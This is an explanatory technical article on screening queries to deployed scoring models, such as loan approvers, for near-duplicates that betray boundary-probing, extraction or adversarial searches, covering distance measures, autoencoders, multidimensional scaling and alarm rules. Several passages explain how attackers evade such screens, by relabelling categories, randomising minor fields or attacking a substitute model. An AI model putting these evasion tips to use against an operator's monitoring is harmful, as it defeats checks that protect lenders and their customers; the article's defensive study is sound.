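# Screening model queries for duplicates and near-duplicates at scoring time

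## What duplicate screening is and what it looks for

Duplicate screening is a security measure for deployed machine-learning models. The model's operator records recent prediction requests, counts how many closely resemble each new one, and intervenes when the count gets too high. Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse personal loans, and forty applications arrive in one afternoon with the same age, employer, address, debts and loan amount. Only the stated income differs, rising from 1,900 to 2,290 euros a month in steps of ten. A check on single applications would let them all through, because any one of them could come from an ordinary borrower. Together, they suggest that somebody is looking for the lowest income the model will accept.

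Patrick Hall, then at the software company H2O.ai, proposed the measure for models of this kind in 2019, in O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*. In his two-sentence description, the operator counts the similar records that reach the model over some time span and takes corrective action if there are too many. The operator may first replace each record with a shorter list of numbers, using an autoencoder (a neural network that compresses a record and rebuilds it), multidimensional scaling (which places records on a map that roughly preserves the distances between them) or a similar method, and then count similar records in that reduced-dimensional space. Hall did not specify how close two records must be to count as similar, how many are too many, how long the time span should last or what the action should be.

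He also proposed adding a column to the data called `num_similar_queries` to hold the count. The column is useless when developers first train a model, because no one has yet sent the model any queries to count. Once the model is in service, the operator can fill in the current count for each new record and use it to send suspicious requests to a human or to retrain the model.

Hall presented all this as an attempt to "brainstorm" about linear and tree-based models trained on static data sets. He wrote that he was not a security expert, and he reported no experiments. He listed duplicate screening only as a defence against people who copy a favoured profile. For people who search for a weak spot by trial and error, he suggested other tools, including extra authentication and limits on rapid requests.

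Most research on using duplicate screening against trial-and-error searches concerns image classifiers. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector that stores each user's past queries and flags any new query that is too close to its nearest predecessors. Researchers now call such systems stateful defences because they depend on stored queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) breaks them down into a classifier, a feature extractor with a distance measure, a store of queries and a threshold. Hall's proposal has the same basic structure, so the image experiments are relevant to it, but they do not test it on loan records.

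### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring time | The moment at which a deployed model receives a record and returns a prediction | An applicant submits a form and the lender's model returns a risk score |
| Query | One record, image or text that someone sends to the model for a prediction | One completed loan application |
| Account | The identity under which queries arrive | A broker's login to an insurer's quotation system |
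| Model probing | Sending a planned series of queries to learn how a model behaves | A broker requests the same car-insurance quote for a driver aged 24, 25, 26 and so on |
| Model extraction | Training a copy of a model on the answers it returns to queries | A rival insurer collects thousands of quotes and trains its own pricing model on them |
| Adversarial example | An input that someone alters on purpose so that the model gives a wrong prediction | An applicant shifts a few figures until the model approves a loan it would refuse on the true ones |
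| Impersonation | Submitting the characteristics of another person or thing to get the prediction the model gives to it | An applicant copies the job, income and housing history of a borrower who gets the lowest rate |

Sources use the term "model extraction" slightly differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies it to any attack that extracts details of a model's architecture or parameters. *Warning Signs* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues, 2019), a report that Hall co-wrote, is closer to the table and describes using a model's outputs to recreate the model. Every customer of an online lender has what Vassilev and colleagues call query access, the ability to send queries and receive predictions, which is enough for an outsider to attempt any of the attacks in the table.

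Hall distinguished adversarial examples from impersonation by where the false data come from. An adversarial example can be an odd, even random-looking, combination of values that happens to fool the model. An impersonator copies the details of a real customer, patient or transaction, so the record is plausible. An attacker searching for an adversarial example tends to submit many near-copies, but impersonation produces repeats only when several people use the same profile or one person uses it several times. The screen therefore has no repeats to count from a single careful impersonator unless the genuine record is still in the history.

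### Why a search leaves near-duplicates behind

Chen and colleagues use the usual formal definition of an adversarial example, which is an input *x′* that lies within a small distance ε of a natural input *x* but that the model classifies differently, so *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε and *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x′*). An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which small change will work, but one with only query access has to search for it by sending *x* + δ₁, then *x* + δ₂, then *x* + δ₃, and observing the model's answers.

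These queries are close together partly because the attacker moves in small steps from one candidate to the next. The attacker also has to test a cluster of points around each candidate if the model returns only "approve" or "refuse", because a single answer doesn't show how far away the boundary is or in which direction it lies. The attacker estimates the direction by seeing which points flip the decision. Chen and colleagues stress that the points must lie close together or the estimate will be poor.

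The loan case shows the same thing in one dimension. Suppose an applicant knows that the model rejects an application with an annual income of 20,000 euros and approves one with 60,000, all else equal. The quickest way to find the boundary is to try the midpoint, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. Ten queries narrow the gap from 40,000 euros to about 39 euros. After the fifth query the gap is 1,250 euros, so the remaining queries all fall within 1,250 euros of one another. An attacker who wants to locate the boundary more precisely has to send queries that are closer together.

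Ten queries is not many, though, so results from images should be applied to loans with caution. The images in the experiments of Chen and colleagues measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which gives an attacker 3,072 numbers to adjust. A loan application may have a few dozen fields, and an applicant can falsify only some of them. According to OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes software security advice, an evasion attack without knowledge of the model typically takes thousands of queries. A search through a short form could take far fewer, and a count threshold that suits images might then be too high to detect it.

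In one real lending case, the bank's own staff did the searching. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A rating system automatically rejected any application that scored worse than a cut-off. Loan officers could not overrule a rejection, but they could change the inputs and request a new score, and their bonuses depended on the volume of loans they made. They ran 442,255 scoring trials, or 1.83 per application. The number of trials jumped for applications that had just missed the cut-off, and when the bank moved the cut-off in January 2009, the jump moved with it.

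One application from 4 May 2009 shows the method. The officer entered a loan of 4,000 euros for a customer with a monthly income of 1,900 euros and liabilities of 23,000. The rating was 12 against a cut-off of 11, and the system rejected the loan. The officer raised the income to 1,950 and cut the liabilities to 10,000, which lowered the rating to 11. The officer then changed the liabilities to 19,000, and the system rejected the loan again. The officer put them back to 10,000 and booked the loan.

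Berg and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of trials went with a 10 to 15 percent rise in default rates, after controlling for loan, customer and officer characteristics. Defaults were also higher when officers spent less time on each trial, which fits manipulation better than careful correction. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) put the cost to the bank at 1.5 percentage points of return on equity in the later journal version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*. The bank's official systems kept only the last trial for each application. One risk-management system archived every trial, but the bank rarely looked at it.

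This is good evidence that a history of repeated queries can expose gaming of an ordinary scoring model. It is weaker evidence for duplicate screening, because the researchers knew which trials belonged to the same application and never had to recognise a near-duplicate by its contents. That could be difficult in the May 2009 case, where the income changed by 50 euros but the liabilities fell by more than half. Whether those two records count as near-duplicates depends on the measure of distance.

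An attacker can also avoid searching on the target model. In a zero-query attack, the attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, finds an adversarial example on the substitute and submits only that example to the target model. Chen and colleagues state that their detector cannot catch this attack because there is no sequence of queries to examine.

### Four other controls that resemble it

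Operators often run duplicate screening alongside a rate limit, and the two are easy to confuse because both involve counting. A rate limit caps the number of queries from an account, or from everyone, in a given period, whatever the queries contain. It mainly delays an attacker. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about 167 hours at one query per minute. A busy broker with forty different clients could hit a limit of thirty applications a day without doing anything wrong. Forty near-copies spread over a month would stay well below that limit, but a screen with a long enough history would still find them.

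Anomaly detection compares one record with what is normal, which usually means the training data. Hall's example of a strange record is an applicant aged 0 who has spent 99 years at the same address. An anomaly detector should stop that record the first time it arrives, when the duplicate count would still be zero. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes the opposite case, a security camera that repeatedly sends stills of the same scene. Each picture is normal but closely resembles the one before, so a duplicate screen may flag a harmless customer that an anomaly detector would not. Some confusion comes from the tools, since Hall suggested autoencoders for both jobs. The operator can use an autoencoder to pick out records unlike the rest for anomaly detection, or to reduce each record to a shorter list of numbers for comparison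 in duplicate screening.

Hall also proposed monitoring for development data, which looks even more like duplicate screening because it also searches for close matches. The operator compares each incoming record with the records used to build the model, and investigates even a single identical or extremely similar one. This is meant to catch membership inference, an attack that tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The comparison set stays fixed until someone retrains the model, whereas in duplicate screening it changes with every query. Forty near-identical applications may resemble no one in the training data, and a returning borrower whose old loan helped train the model may match a training record but no recent query.

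Developers also remove duplicates from training data, often using similar techniques. They do this before deployment to keep repeated examples from distorting what the model learns or being memorized. Removing these duplicates doesn't show who queries the model later. Hall noted that operators can run his screen at training time as well as live, which makes sense for a model retrained on the records it has scored, because a batch of copied profiles could otherwise enter the next training set.

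"Unwanted input series handling" is the OWASP control closest to Hall's proposal. It includes measuring the similarity between pairs of inputs within a time window, not just consecutive ones, so that an attacker cannot hide a search by mixing in unrelated requests. OWASP recommends using it alongside rate limits and access control. It also warns that legitimate users who test a system methodically can produce the same pattern as an attacker.

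### How to measure errors

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate queries, accounts or time windows that the screen flags. The detection rate is the share of attack queries, accounts or windows that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real attack:

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

Harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar, which *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) identifies as a basic weakness of defences that compare queries one pair at a time. At the bank that Berg and colleagues studied, about 45 percent of all scoring trials were repeats of an earlier application. An alarm on every repeat would have flagged all of these, though some were presumably officers fixing honest mistakes.

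Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that streaming the whole training set through the detector in random order would flag 0.1 percent of the images. This per-query rate comes from a research image dataset, which has no customers resubmitting a form after fixing a typo. Even a rate this low can produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a lender scores 100,000 applications a month, 100 of which belong to attacks. A screen that flags 90 percent of attack queries and 0.1 percent of legitimate ones raises 90 true alarms and about 100 false ones, a precision of 47 percent. If it flags 1 percent of legitimate queries instead, precision drops to about 8 percent.

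Whether the false positive rate is measured per query or per account matters just as much. If false alarms occurred independently on 0.1 percent of queries, an honest broker who sent 1,000 queries would have a 63 percent chance of triggering at least one. An operator who closed accounts at the first alarm would then shut out most honest brokers who sent that many queries, even though the false positive rate per query is only 0.1 percent.

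## Measuring similarity with autoencoders and multidimensional scaling

The simplest way to recognise a repeat is to check whether two queries are the same in every field. This takes almost no computation and catches people who copy a favoured profile without changing it. It fails on the lender's forty applications, because incomes of 1,900, 1,910 and 1,920 euros make three different records. Rounding helps only a little. If the operator rounds every income down to the nearest hundred, the forty applications fall into four groups of ten, but 1,990 and 2,000 are still in different groups, and an attacker who also varies the loan amount splits the groups again.

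Exact matching is still worth running first. Herath, Roughan and Glonek (2021), in *Em-K Indexing for Approximate Query Matching in Large-scale ER*, suggest it as a fast filter before a slower approximate search. They study entity resolution (ER), the task of finding records that refer to the same person or thing. In one of their examples, suspects in a police database have given false names, birth dates or addresses, so an exact search for the real identity finds nothing.

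### Distance on raw records

To match records despite small edits, a screen must measure how far apart two records are. For numeric fields, the usual measure is Euclidean distance, which squares the difference in each field, adds up the squares and takes the square root. If the fields aren't rescaled first, the result depends mostly on their units.

The loan officer's edit of May 2009 added 50 euros to the monthly income and took 13,000 off the liabilities, so the two versions are about 13,000 apart on raw figures. An unrelated applicant with the same liabilities as the original and 2,000 euros more income is only 2,000 away, so the screen would wrongly rank that applicant as the closer match. If incomes at the bank have a standard deviation of 1,000 euros and liabilities one of 20,000, the operator can correct the order by dividing each difference by the standard deviation of its field.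 The edited version is then 0.65 from the original and the unrelated applicant is 2.0 away.

Equal scaling isn't necessarily the best choice, because someone searching for a cut-off changes the fields that are easy to falsify and leaves the rest alone. An operator can pull the trials of one search closer together by giving more weight to fields such as date of birth and less to declared liabilities.

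Categories such as "teacher" and "nurse" can't be subtracted, so they need different treatment from numbers. One option is one-hot coding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies. Another is the measure John Gower published in 1971, which gives each field a difference between 0 and 1 and averages them. For a number, the difference is the gap between the two values divided by the field's range in the data. For a category, it is 0 if the two records agree and 1 if they don't.

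Suppose a record has four fields: income with a range of 10,000 euros, liabilities with a range of 100,000 euros, occupation and housing status. The officer's edit produces differences of 0.005, 0.13, 0 and 0, so Gower's distance is about 0.034. Also changing the occupation from "teacher" to "lecturer" would raise it to about 0.284. That one relabelling adds more than seven times as much distance as the whole change in liabilities, so changing a category is an easy way to escape a screen that uses this measure. The measure is also sensitive to outliers because it depends on each field's range. A single customer with liabilities of 5 million euros would shrink the liabilities difference from 0.13 to less than 0.003.

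For names and addresses, Herath and colleagues mainly used edit distance, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. An operator can divide this distance by the length of the longer string and include the result in the same average.

Adding fields also makes the distances between unrelated records harder to tell apart. If each record has *n* independent fields, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two random records averages *n*/6, with a standard deviation of √(7*n*/180). The standard deviation is 84 percent of the average for two fields and 22 percent for thirty. For the 3,072 colour values in the images that Chen and colleagues used, it would be 2 percent, so almost all unrelated images would be about equally far apart.

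A near-copy is usually much closer to its original than an unrelated record is. If an attacker copies a thirty-field application and changes one field by 0.1, the copy is 0.1 from the original, while an unrelated application is typically about 2.2 away. But the attacker can increase that distance by also putting random values in fields that hardly affect the prediction. Five such fields would move the copy from 0.1 to about 0.9 away. In *Cascaded Dimension Reduction for Effective Anomaly Detection*, Zhuo, Moon and colleagues give irrelevant and noisy fields as one reason to reduce records to fewer numbers before comparing them, along with sparse data and the amount of computation that many fields require. Reduction is possible because real fields overlap. Income, rent and loan amount tend to rise together, so a thirty-field form contains much less information than thirty independent fields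 would.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network with a narrow middle. Its first half, the encoder *e*, turns a record *x* into a shorter list of numbers called the code, *z* = *e*(*x*). The narrow layer that holds the code is the bottleneck. The second half, the decoder *d*, turns the code back into a record of the original length. Training adjusts both halves to minimise a reconstruction loss, such as the average over all training records of

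‖*x* − *d*(*e*(*x*))‖²

where the double bars stand for Euclidean length. Because the bottleneck is too small to pass the whole record through, the network has to exploit regularities in the data.

One of the data sets Zhuo and colleagues used has 494,021 network logs, each with 41 fields, seven of them categorical. One-hot coding expands each log to 120 numbers. Their encoder reduces these to 60, then 30, then 10, and the decoder reverses the sequence. A loan application could go through a similar network.

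Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method, also shortens records, but only by taking weighted sums of the fields. It keeps the few directions in which the data vary most. An autoencoder can also capture curved patterns, and Zhuo and colleagues found that it generally rebuilt images of handwritten digits better than PCA when the compressed code was small. Choosing the size of the code is mostly guesswork, so they trained an autoencoder with a large code, applied PCA to the codes and kept components until further ones added little. In one example, this reduced the code from 128 numbers to about 14.

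An autoencoder provides two measurements, and a duplicate screen needs the first:

- The distance between codes, ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*y*)‖, compares two records and indicates how alike they are.
- The reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *d*(*e*(*x*))‖, involves one record and indicates how strange it is compared with the training data.

An autoencoder should give forty near-copies of an ordinary loan application codes that are close together, and it should reconstruct each copy with low error. The reconstruction error should be high for the applicant aged 0 in Hall's O'Reilly article.

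Success at anomaly detection doesn't show that a method will work for duplicate screening. Zhuo and colleagues fed their reduced codes to anomaly detectors and treated the tilt of a handwritten 8 as noise that the reduction should remove. In a duplicate screen, the same smoothing could cancel the random values that an attacker puts in unimportant fields, but it could also erase the details that distinguish two honest applicants.

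There is a more basic problem. The reconstruction loss compares each record with its own reconstruction and never compares two records, so nothing in it requires similar records to have similar codes. Suppose that all records lie along a line and a number *t* between 0 and 1 gives the position of each. An encoder that outputs *t* allows perfect reconstruction. So does one that outputs *t*³, provided that the decoder takes the cube root. The loss is zero in both cases, but the distances differ:

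| Pair of positions | True distance | Distance between codes *t*³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.271 |
| 0 and 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.047 |

With a distance threshold of 0.05 on the codes, the screen would match the first pair, miss the second and match the third, even though the third pair is more than three times as far apart as either of the others. The same construction works in more dimensions, because any reversible distortion of the codes leaves the loss unchanged if the decoder undoes it.

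Some protection exists in one direction. If the decoder never stretches a distance by more than a factor *L*, then going from *x* to its reconstruction, across to the reconstruction of *y*, and from there to *y* gives

‖*x* − *y*‖ ≤ ‖*x* − *d*(*e*(*x*))‖ + *L*‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*y*)‖ + ‖*y* − *d*(*e*(*y*))‖

Two records with identical codes can therefore be no further apart than the sum of their reconstruction errors. An operator who sees matching codes and two small errors has good reason to believe the match. But a steep encoder can still give distant codes to two nearly identical records, which is the error an attacker wants. Operators can look for this error by making small edits to real applications and measuring how far the codes move.

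Another option is to change how the encoder is trained. Training on pairs of similar queries addresses the problem directly, while VarDetect, a detector for model extraction, uses a variational autoencoder to compare the distribution of a user's queries with that of normal ones. In entity resolution, *A Survey on Efficient Processing of Similarity Queries over Neural Embeddings* (2022) describes a system that learns codes for database records and treats two records as the same entity if each is the other's nearest neighbour. The survey rates methods of this kind as state of the art, which is encouraging for learned codes in general but is little evidence about codes from an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input.

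### Multidimensional scaling

Multidimensional scaling starts from a table of distances between records instead of the records. The distances can come from Gower's measure, edit distance or any other measure that gives a number for each pair of records. The method then searches for points in *k*-dimensional space whose distances from each other match the table as closely as possible.

One version, least-squares scaling, minimises a quantity called stress. If δᵢⱼ is the distance in the table between records *i* and *j*, and *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are their points, the raw stress is

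σ = Σ (‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖ − δᵢⱼ)²

summed over all pairs. A computer reduces it by moving the points a little at a time. The search can stop at an arrangement that no small move improves even though a better one exists, as Platt (2005), in *FastMap, MetricMap, and Landmark MDS are all Nyström Algorithms*, warns of methods of this type.

Classical scaling avoids the search and computes the coordinates directly:

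1. Square every distance in the table.
2. Double-centre the result. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½. Call the new table *B*.
3. Find the eigenvectors of *B*, which are the lists of numbers *u* that *B* only stretches, so that *Bu* = λ*u*. The stretching factor λ is the eigenvalue.
4. Keep the *k* eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues, scaled to length 1. The coordinate of record *i* on axis *j* is √λⱼ times the *i*th entry of the *j*th eigenvector.

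Suppose that four loan applications have two fields, already scaled, with the values A = (−2, 0), B = (2, 0), C = (0, −1) and D = (0, 1). These are their squared distances, with the row means on the right:

| | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 16 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| B | 16 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 |

The mean of the whole table is 5. The entry for A and B becomes −½(16 − 6.5 − 6.5 + 5) = −4, and the rest follow in the same way:

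| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The positive eigenvalues are 8, with eigenvector (−1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, and 2, with eigenvector (0, 0, −1, 1)/√2. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives first coordinates of −2, 2, 0 and 0 and second coordinates of 0, 0, −1 and 1. With both axes, classical scaling recovers the original records from their distances alone.

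If the operator reduces the data to one dimension, only the first axis remains. A is at −2, B is at 2, and C and D are both at 0. C and D were 2 apart, but a screen that uses the reduced representation will count them as exact duplicates at any distance threshold.

### Giving a new query its coordinates

The procedure above has no step for adding a fifth application. *nSimplex Zen* (2023) points out that classical scaling produces coordinates for the records in its table but no rule for transforming others. An operator could add the new record to the table and recompute everything, but would have to do this for each query, and the old coordinates may shift each time.

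Landmark scaling solves this. de Silva and Tenenbaum, in *Global Versus Local Methods in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, run classical scaling only on a small set of *m* records, the landmarks. They then place every other record by its distances to the landmarks, which they compare to the way a GPS receiver finds its position. If *a* is the list of squared distances from the new record to the landmarks and *r* is the list of row means from the landmarks' own table of squared distances, the new record's coordinate on axis *j* is

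*y*ⱼ = −½ · (*u*ⱼ · (*a* − *r*)) / √λⱼ

where the dot between the lists means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. According to Ouyang, Kong and Qi (2025), in *Landmark MDS Revisited for Sensor Network Localization with Anchors*, Gower had reached the same answer by a different route in the 1960s.

To place a fifth application E = (1, 3) on the single axis above, the operator first finds its squared distances to A, B, C and D, which are 18, 10, 17 and 5. Subtracting the row means leaves 11.5, 3.5, 13.5 and 1.5. The eigenvector divided by √8 is (−¼, ¼, 0, 0), so the formula gives −½(−11.5/4 + 3.5/4) = 1, which is E's first field. The axis doesn't record the second field, so an application with the values (1, −3) would land on the same spot although it is 6 away from E.

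With *m* landmarks and *k* axes, placing each query requires *m* distances and about *mk* multiplications, regardless of the number of records in the history. For 100 landmarks and ten axes, that is 100 distances and 1,000 multiplications. Finding the new point's neighbours takes additional computation. The eigenvector calculation takes time proportional to *m*³, but the operator runs it only when the landmarks change.

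The landmarks have to span the space. De Silva and Tenenbaum showed that if the distances fit exactly into *k* dimensions, *k* + 1 landmarks in general position are enough to locate every record, up to rotating and shifting the whole map. With real data, they recommend a few more, chosen at random. If the landmarks barely spread out in some direction, the eigenvalue for that axis is tiny, and the formula divides by its square root, which magnifies any error in the distances.

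Adding landmarks stops improving accuracy fairly soon. Platt placed 9,603 news articles in 50 dimensions and measured the relative error in the distances after the best overall rescaling. The error was 0.417 with 150 landmarks, 0.380 with 300 and 0.386 with 600, while processor time rose from 2.5 seconds to 8.1 and then 52.2. The number of dimensions mattered more. With 600 landmarks, the error fell from 0.659 in five dimensions to 0.298 in 200. Articles described by 22,226 word features are an extreme case, but they show that a map with few dimensions can get distances badly wrong.

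Least-squares scaling places a new record by holding the landmarks still and moving only the new point until its distances to them fit as well as possible. In *High Performance Out-of-sample Embedding Techniques for Multidimensional Scaling* (2021), Herath and colleagues replaced this search with a neural network that predicts the coordinates from the landmark distances. The network was about 3,800 times faster on average and similarly accurate.

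### Why classical scaling keeps the near-duplicates

Classical scaling makes errors in only one direction, provided that the distances in the table are Euclidean. The proof has three steps.

The centred record *z*ᵢ is record *i* minus the average record. The squared distance between records *i* and *j* is ‖*z*ᵢ‖² + ‖*z*ⱼ‖² − 2*z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ. If *s* is the average of all the ‖*z*ᵢ‖², the mean of row *i* is ‖*z*ᵢ‖² + *s*, because the centred records add up to zero and the cross terms cancel. The mean of the whole table is 2*s*. Double-centring therefore leaves only −2*z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ, and multiplying by −½ gives *z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ, so *B* is the table of inner products of the centred records.

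Second, let *Z* be the matrix whose rows are the centred records, so that *B* = *ZZ*ᵀ. Like any matrix, *Z* has a singular value decomposition *Z* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where the columns of *U* are perpendicular and have length 1, as do those of *V*, and Σ is diagonal. Then *B* = *U*Σ²*U*ᵀ, so the eigenvectors of *B* are the columns of *U*, and the square roots of its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of Σ. The coordinates from step 4 of classical scaling are the first *k* columns of *U*Σ, which equal the first *k* columns of *ZV*. The *j*th coordinate of record *i* is therefore *v*ⱼ·*z*ᵢ, its position along a fixed direction *v*ⱼ, so classical scaling is an orthogonal projection of the records.

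Third, the squared distance between two projected records is the sum of (*v*ⱼ·(*z*ᵢ − *z*ₗ))² over the *k* directions kept. The squared distance between the full records is the same sum over all directions. Every term is zero or positive, so leaving some out can't increase the total.

Two records within the distance threshold of each other therefore stay within it after reduction. The screen misses no near-duplicates, but it also flags false ones, such as C and D. *Out-of-Sample Embedding with Proximity Data* (Trosset, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the landmark formula projects a new record into the same space, so the same holds for new queries. In the paper's own example, two new points that are 18 apart land on the same coordinate.

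Platt found that his three methods tended to underestimate distances, as expected from the proof. He called a linear rescaling harmless in most applications, where only relative distances matter. But absolute distances matter in a duplicate screen with a fixed threshold. If the operator scales up the reduced distances to make them right on average, some true near-duplicates will exceed the threshold, and the guarantee will no longer hold.

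The operator can remove the false matches by using the reduced representation to find candidate pairs and then measuring the full distance for those pairs only. C and D would be candidates, but their full distance of 2 would rule them out if the threshold were 1. Herath and colleagues used a similar second step in their name search, going back to the original strings and applying an edit-distance threshold. To measure full distances, the operator has to keep the full records in the history.

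A partial remedy that takes less work is to store the new record's distance from the axis as an extra coordinate. For Euclidean distances, this can be calculated from the existing landmark distances. The mean of *a* minus half the mean of the landmarks' table gives the record's squared distance from the landmarks' centre, which for E is 12.5 − 2.5 = 10. E's coordinate accounts for 1² = 1 of this, so the remaining 9 means that E lies 3 away from the axis. If the operator stores this 3, E no longer coincides with a record at (1, 0), and distances still cannot grow. E still coincides with a record at (1, −3), because the extra coordinate doesn't show which side of the axis a record is on.

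Trosset and colleagues also describe restricted reconstruction, an alternative to projection that preserves such differences better. It allows the map to turn toward a new record while keeping the distances between landmarks fixed. However, to separate several new records from one another, it needs the distances between them, and a duplicate screen uses the reduced representation to avoid computing those distances. Projection with a second check on the full records therefore suits a duplicate screen better.

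Gower's distance isn't Euclidean. Suppose two numeric fields each take only their lowest or highest value, which gives four possible records at the corners of a square. Gower's distance is 0.5 between corners that share a side and 1 between opposite corners. In Euclidean space, a record 0.5 from each of two opposite corners would have to be halfway between them. Both remaining corners would need that same position, but they are 1 apart. Classical scaling therefore produces a negative eigenvalue, which has no real square root, so step 4 discards it. The two remaining axes put neighbouring corners 0.707 apart instead of 0.5, so a screen with a threshold of 0.6 would miss those pairs.

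The operator can fix this by taking the square root of Gower's distance before scaling. Each field's contribution then behaves like a squared Euclidean distance, and so does their average, as long as no fields are missing. Square roots keep the order of distances, so a threshold of 0.04 on the original measure becomes 0.2. No similar fix exists for least-squares scaling, which may push two near-duplicates apart if that improves the fit for other pairs.

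### Choosing between the two methods

The operator doesn't need landmarks for purely numeric records with Euclidean distances. The projection argument shows that classical scaling gives the same coordinates as PCA in this case, so the operator can compute the directions *v*ⱼ once and multiply each new record by them. Scaling becomes useful when the operator has only a measure of distance, as with names, addresses or mixed forms.

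| | Autoencoder | Landmark classical scaling |
|---|---|---|
| New records | The encoder gives a code directly | The operator measures distances to all landmarks and applies the formula |
| Speed per query | One pass through the encoder | *m* distances and about *mk* multiplications |
| Retraining | The operator trains a new network and encodes the history again | The operator chooses new landmarks and places the history again |
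| Mixed data | One-hot coding and a suitable loss for each type of field | Any distance works, but the guarantee requires a Euclidean one |
| Near-duplicates lost | Possible, with no general limit | None, if distances are Euclidean and the threshold is unchanged |

Speed is unlikely to decide the choice between an autoencoder and landmark scaling. The encoder that Zhuo and colleagues used for network logs needs 9,300 multiplications per record to reduce 120 numbers to ten. Landmark scaling with 100 landmarks and ten axes needs about 13,000 for the same records, 12,000 of them to calculate the distances. Both are trivial for a modern computer, but edit distances on long text fields would slow landmark scaling considerably.

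Retraining causes more trouble, because it changes the meaning of the stored numbers. If a lender launches a new type of loan and retrains its autoencoder, the old codes can't be compared with the new ones, and the old distance threshold may no longer fit. Landmarks can also go out of date. *Online landmark replacement for out-of-sample dimensionality reduction methods* (2023) proposes a way to replace them during operation that works for any method of this kind, as long as a distance is defined between every two records. With both autoencoders and multidimensional scaling, the operator can rebuild the history only from stored records or something equivalent.

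The number of dimensions needed depends heavily on the data. Herath and colleagues chose seven for records with a first name and a surname, since the stress had mostly levelled off by that point, and expected to need more if fields such as address and gender were added. *xDup* (2026), which describes a system that helps humanitarian organisations find people registered more than once, considered a related method that represents each record by its similarity to a set of reference values. It estimated that this method would need at least 30 dimensions to be accurate enough against a large database.

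None of the scaling studies above tested Hall's idea of using the method to count similar queries to a predictive model. The closest is the name search by Herath and colleagues, which used least-squares scaling with 100 landmarks to match 500 misspelt names against 5,000 stored ones. It retrieved the 150 nearest neighbours for each misspelt name, found 432 of the 500 correct matches, and took 0.07 seconds per query on a desktop computer.

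The detection rate was 86 percent per query, for accidental errors of at most two characters per name. Every query had exactly one true match, and the stored names never changed. In a duplicate screen, however, most queries should have no match, an attacker chooses the edits, and each query joins the history as soon as it arrives. Herath and colleagues noted that adding records would require changes, because their search tree can become unbalanced.

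## Counting near neighbours in the query history

An operator can use a reduced representation to measure the distance between any two queries, but a screen also needs a rule for when those distances should raise an alarm. Most of the tested systems use one of two rules. Both depend only on the closest queries in the history, unlike tests on the whole distribution of a user's queries.

### Two alarm rules

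Let *q* be the new query, *d*(*q*, *h*) its distance from a stored query *h*, *r* the distance threshold and *c* the count threshold. Under the count rule, the operator computes

*N*(*q*) = the number of stored queries *h* with *d*(*q*, *h*) ≤ *r*

and raises an alarm if *N*(*q*) ≥ *c*. This is the rule Hall described in words, and *N*(*q*) is the number that would go into his `num_similar_queries` column.

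Under the mean rule, the operator sorts the distances so that *d*₁ is the smallest, *d*₂ the next smallest and so on, and averages the first *k*:

*M*(*q*) = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

The alarm goes off if *M*(*q*) is below a threshold ρ.

The history contains at least *c* near-duplicates exactly when the *c*th nearest query is within *r*. The count rule therefore depends on one distance, while the mean rule averages *k* of them, so the two can disagree. Suppose a lender receives an application with a monthly income of 2,000 euros and compares it with stored applications that differ only in income. The lender sets *c* = *k* = 3, *r* = 100 euros and ρ = 60 euros.

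| Three nearest stored incomes | Distances | Count rule | Mean rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,995, 2,010 and 2,150 | 5, 10 and 150 | 2 near-duplicates, no alarm | Mean 55, alarm |
| 1,920, 2,090 and 1,905 | 80, 90 and 95 | 3 near-duplicates, alarm | Mean 88.3, no alarm |
| 1,990, 2,010 and 2,020 | 10, 10 and 20 | 3 near-duplicates, alarm | Mean 13.3, alarm |

In the first row, two very close neighbours bring the mean down even though the third isn't a near-duplicate. In the second, all three neighbours are close enough to count, but none is close enough to bring the mean down.

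The mean rule works badly when the history holds fewer than *k* of an attacker's queries. In the thirty-field example from the previous section, a near-copy was 0.1 from its original and an unrelated record about 2.2 away. If *k* is 50 and only 30 copies are in the history, the other 20 neighbours are unrelated records, and the mean rises from 0.1 to 0.94. A count threshold of 20 would still produce an alarm. However, the count rule ignores how close a near-duplicate is. With *r* = 100 euros, an exact copy counts the same as an application 99 euros away, and one 101 euros away doesn't count.

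### An encoder trained on pairs

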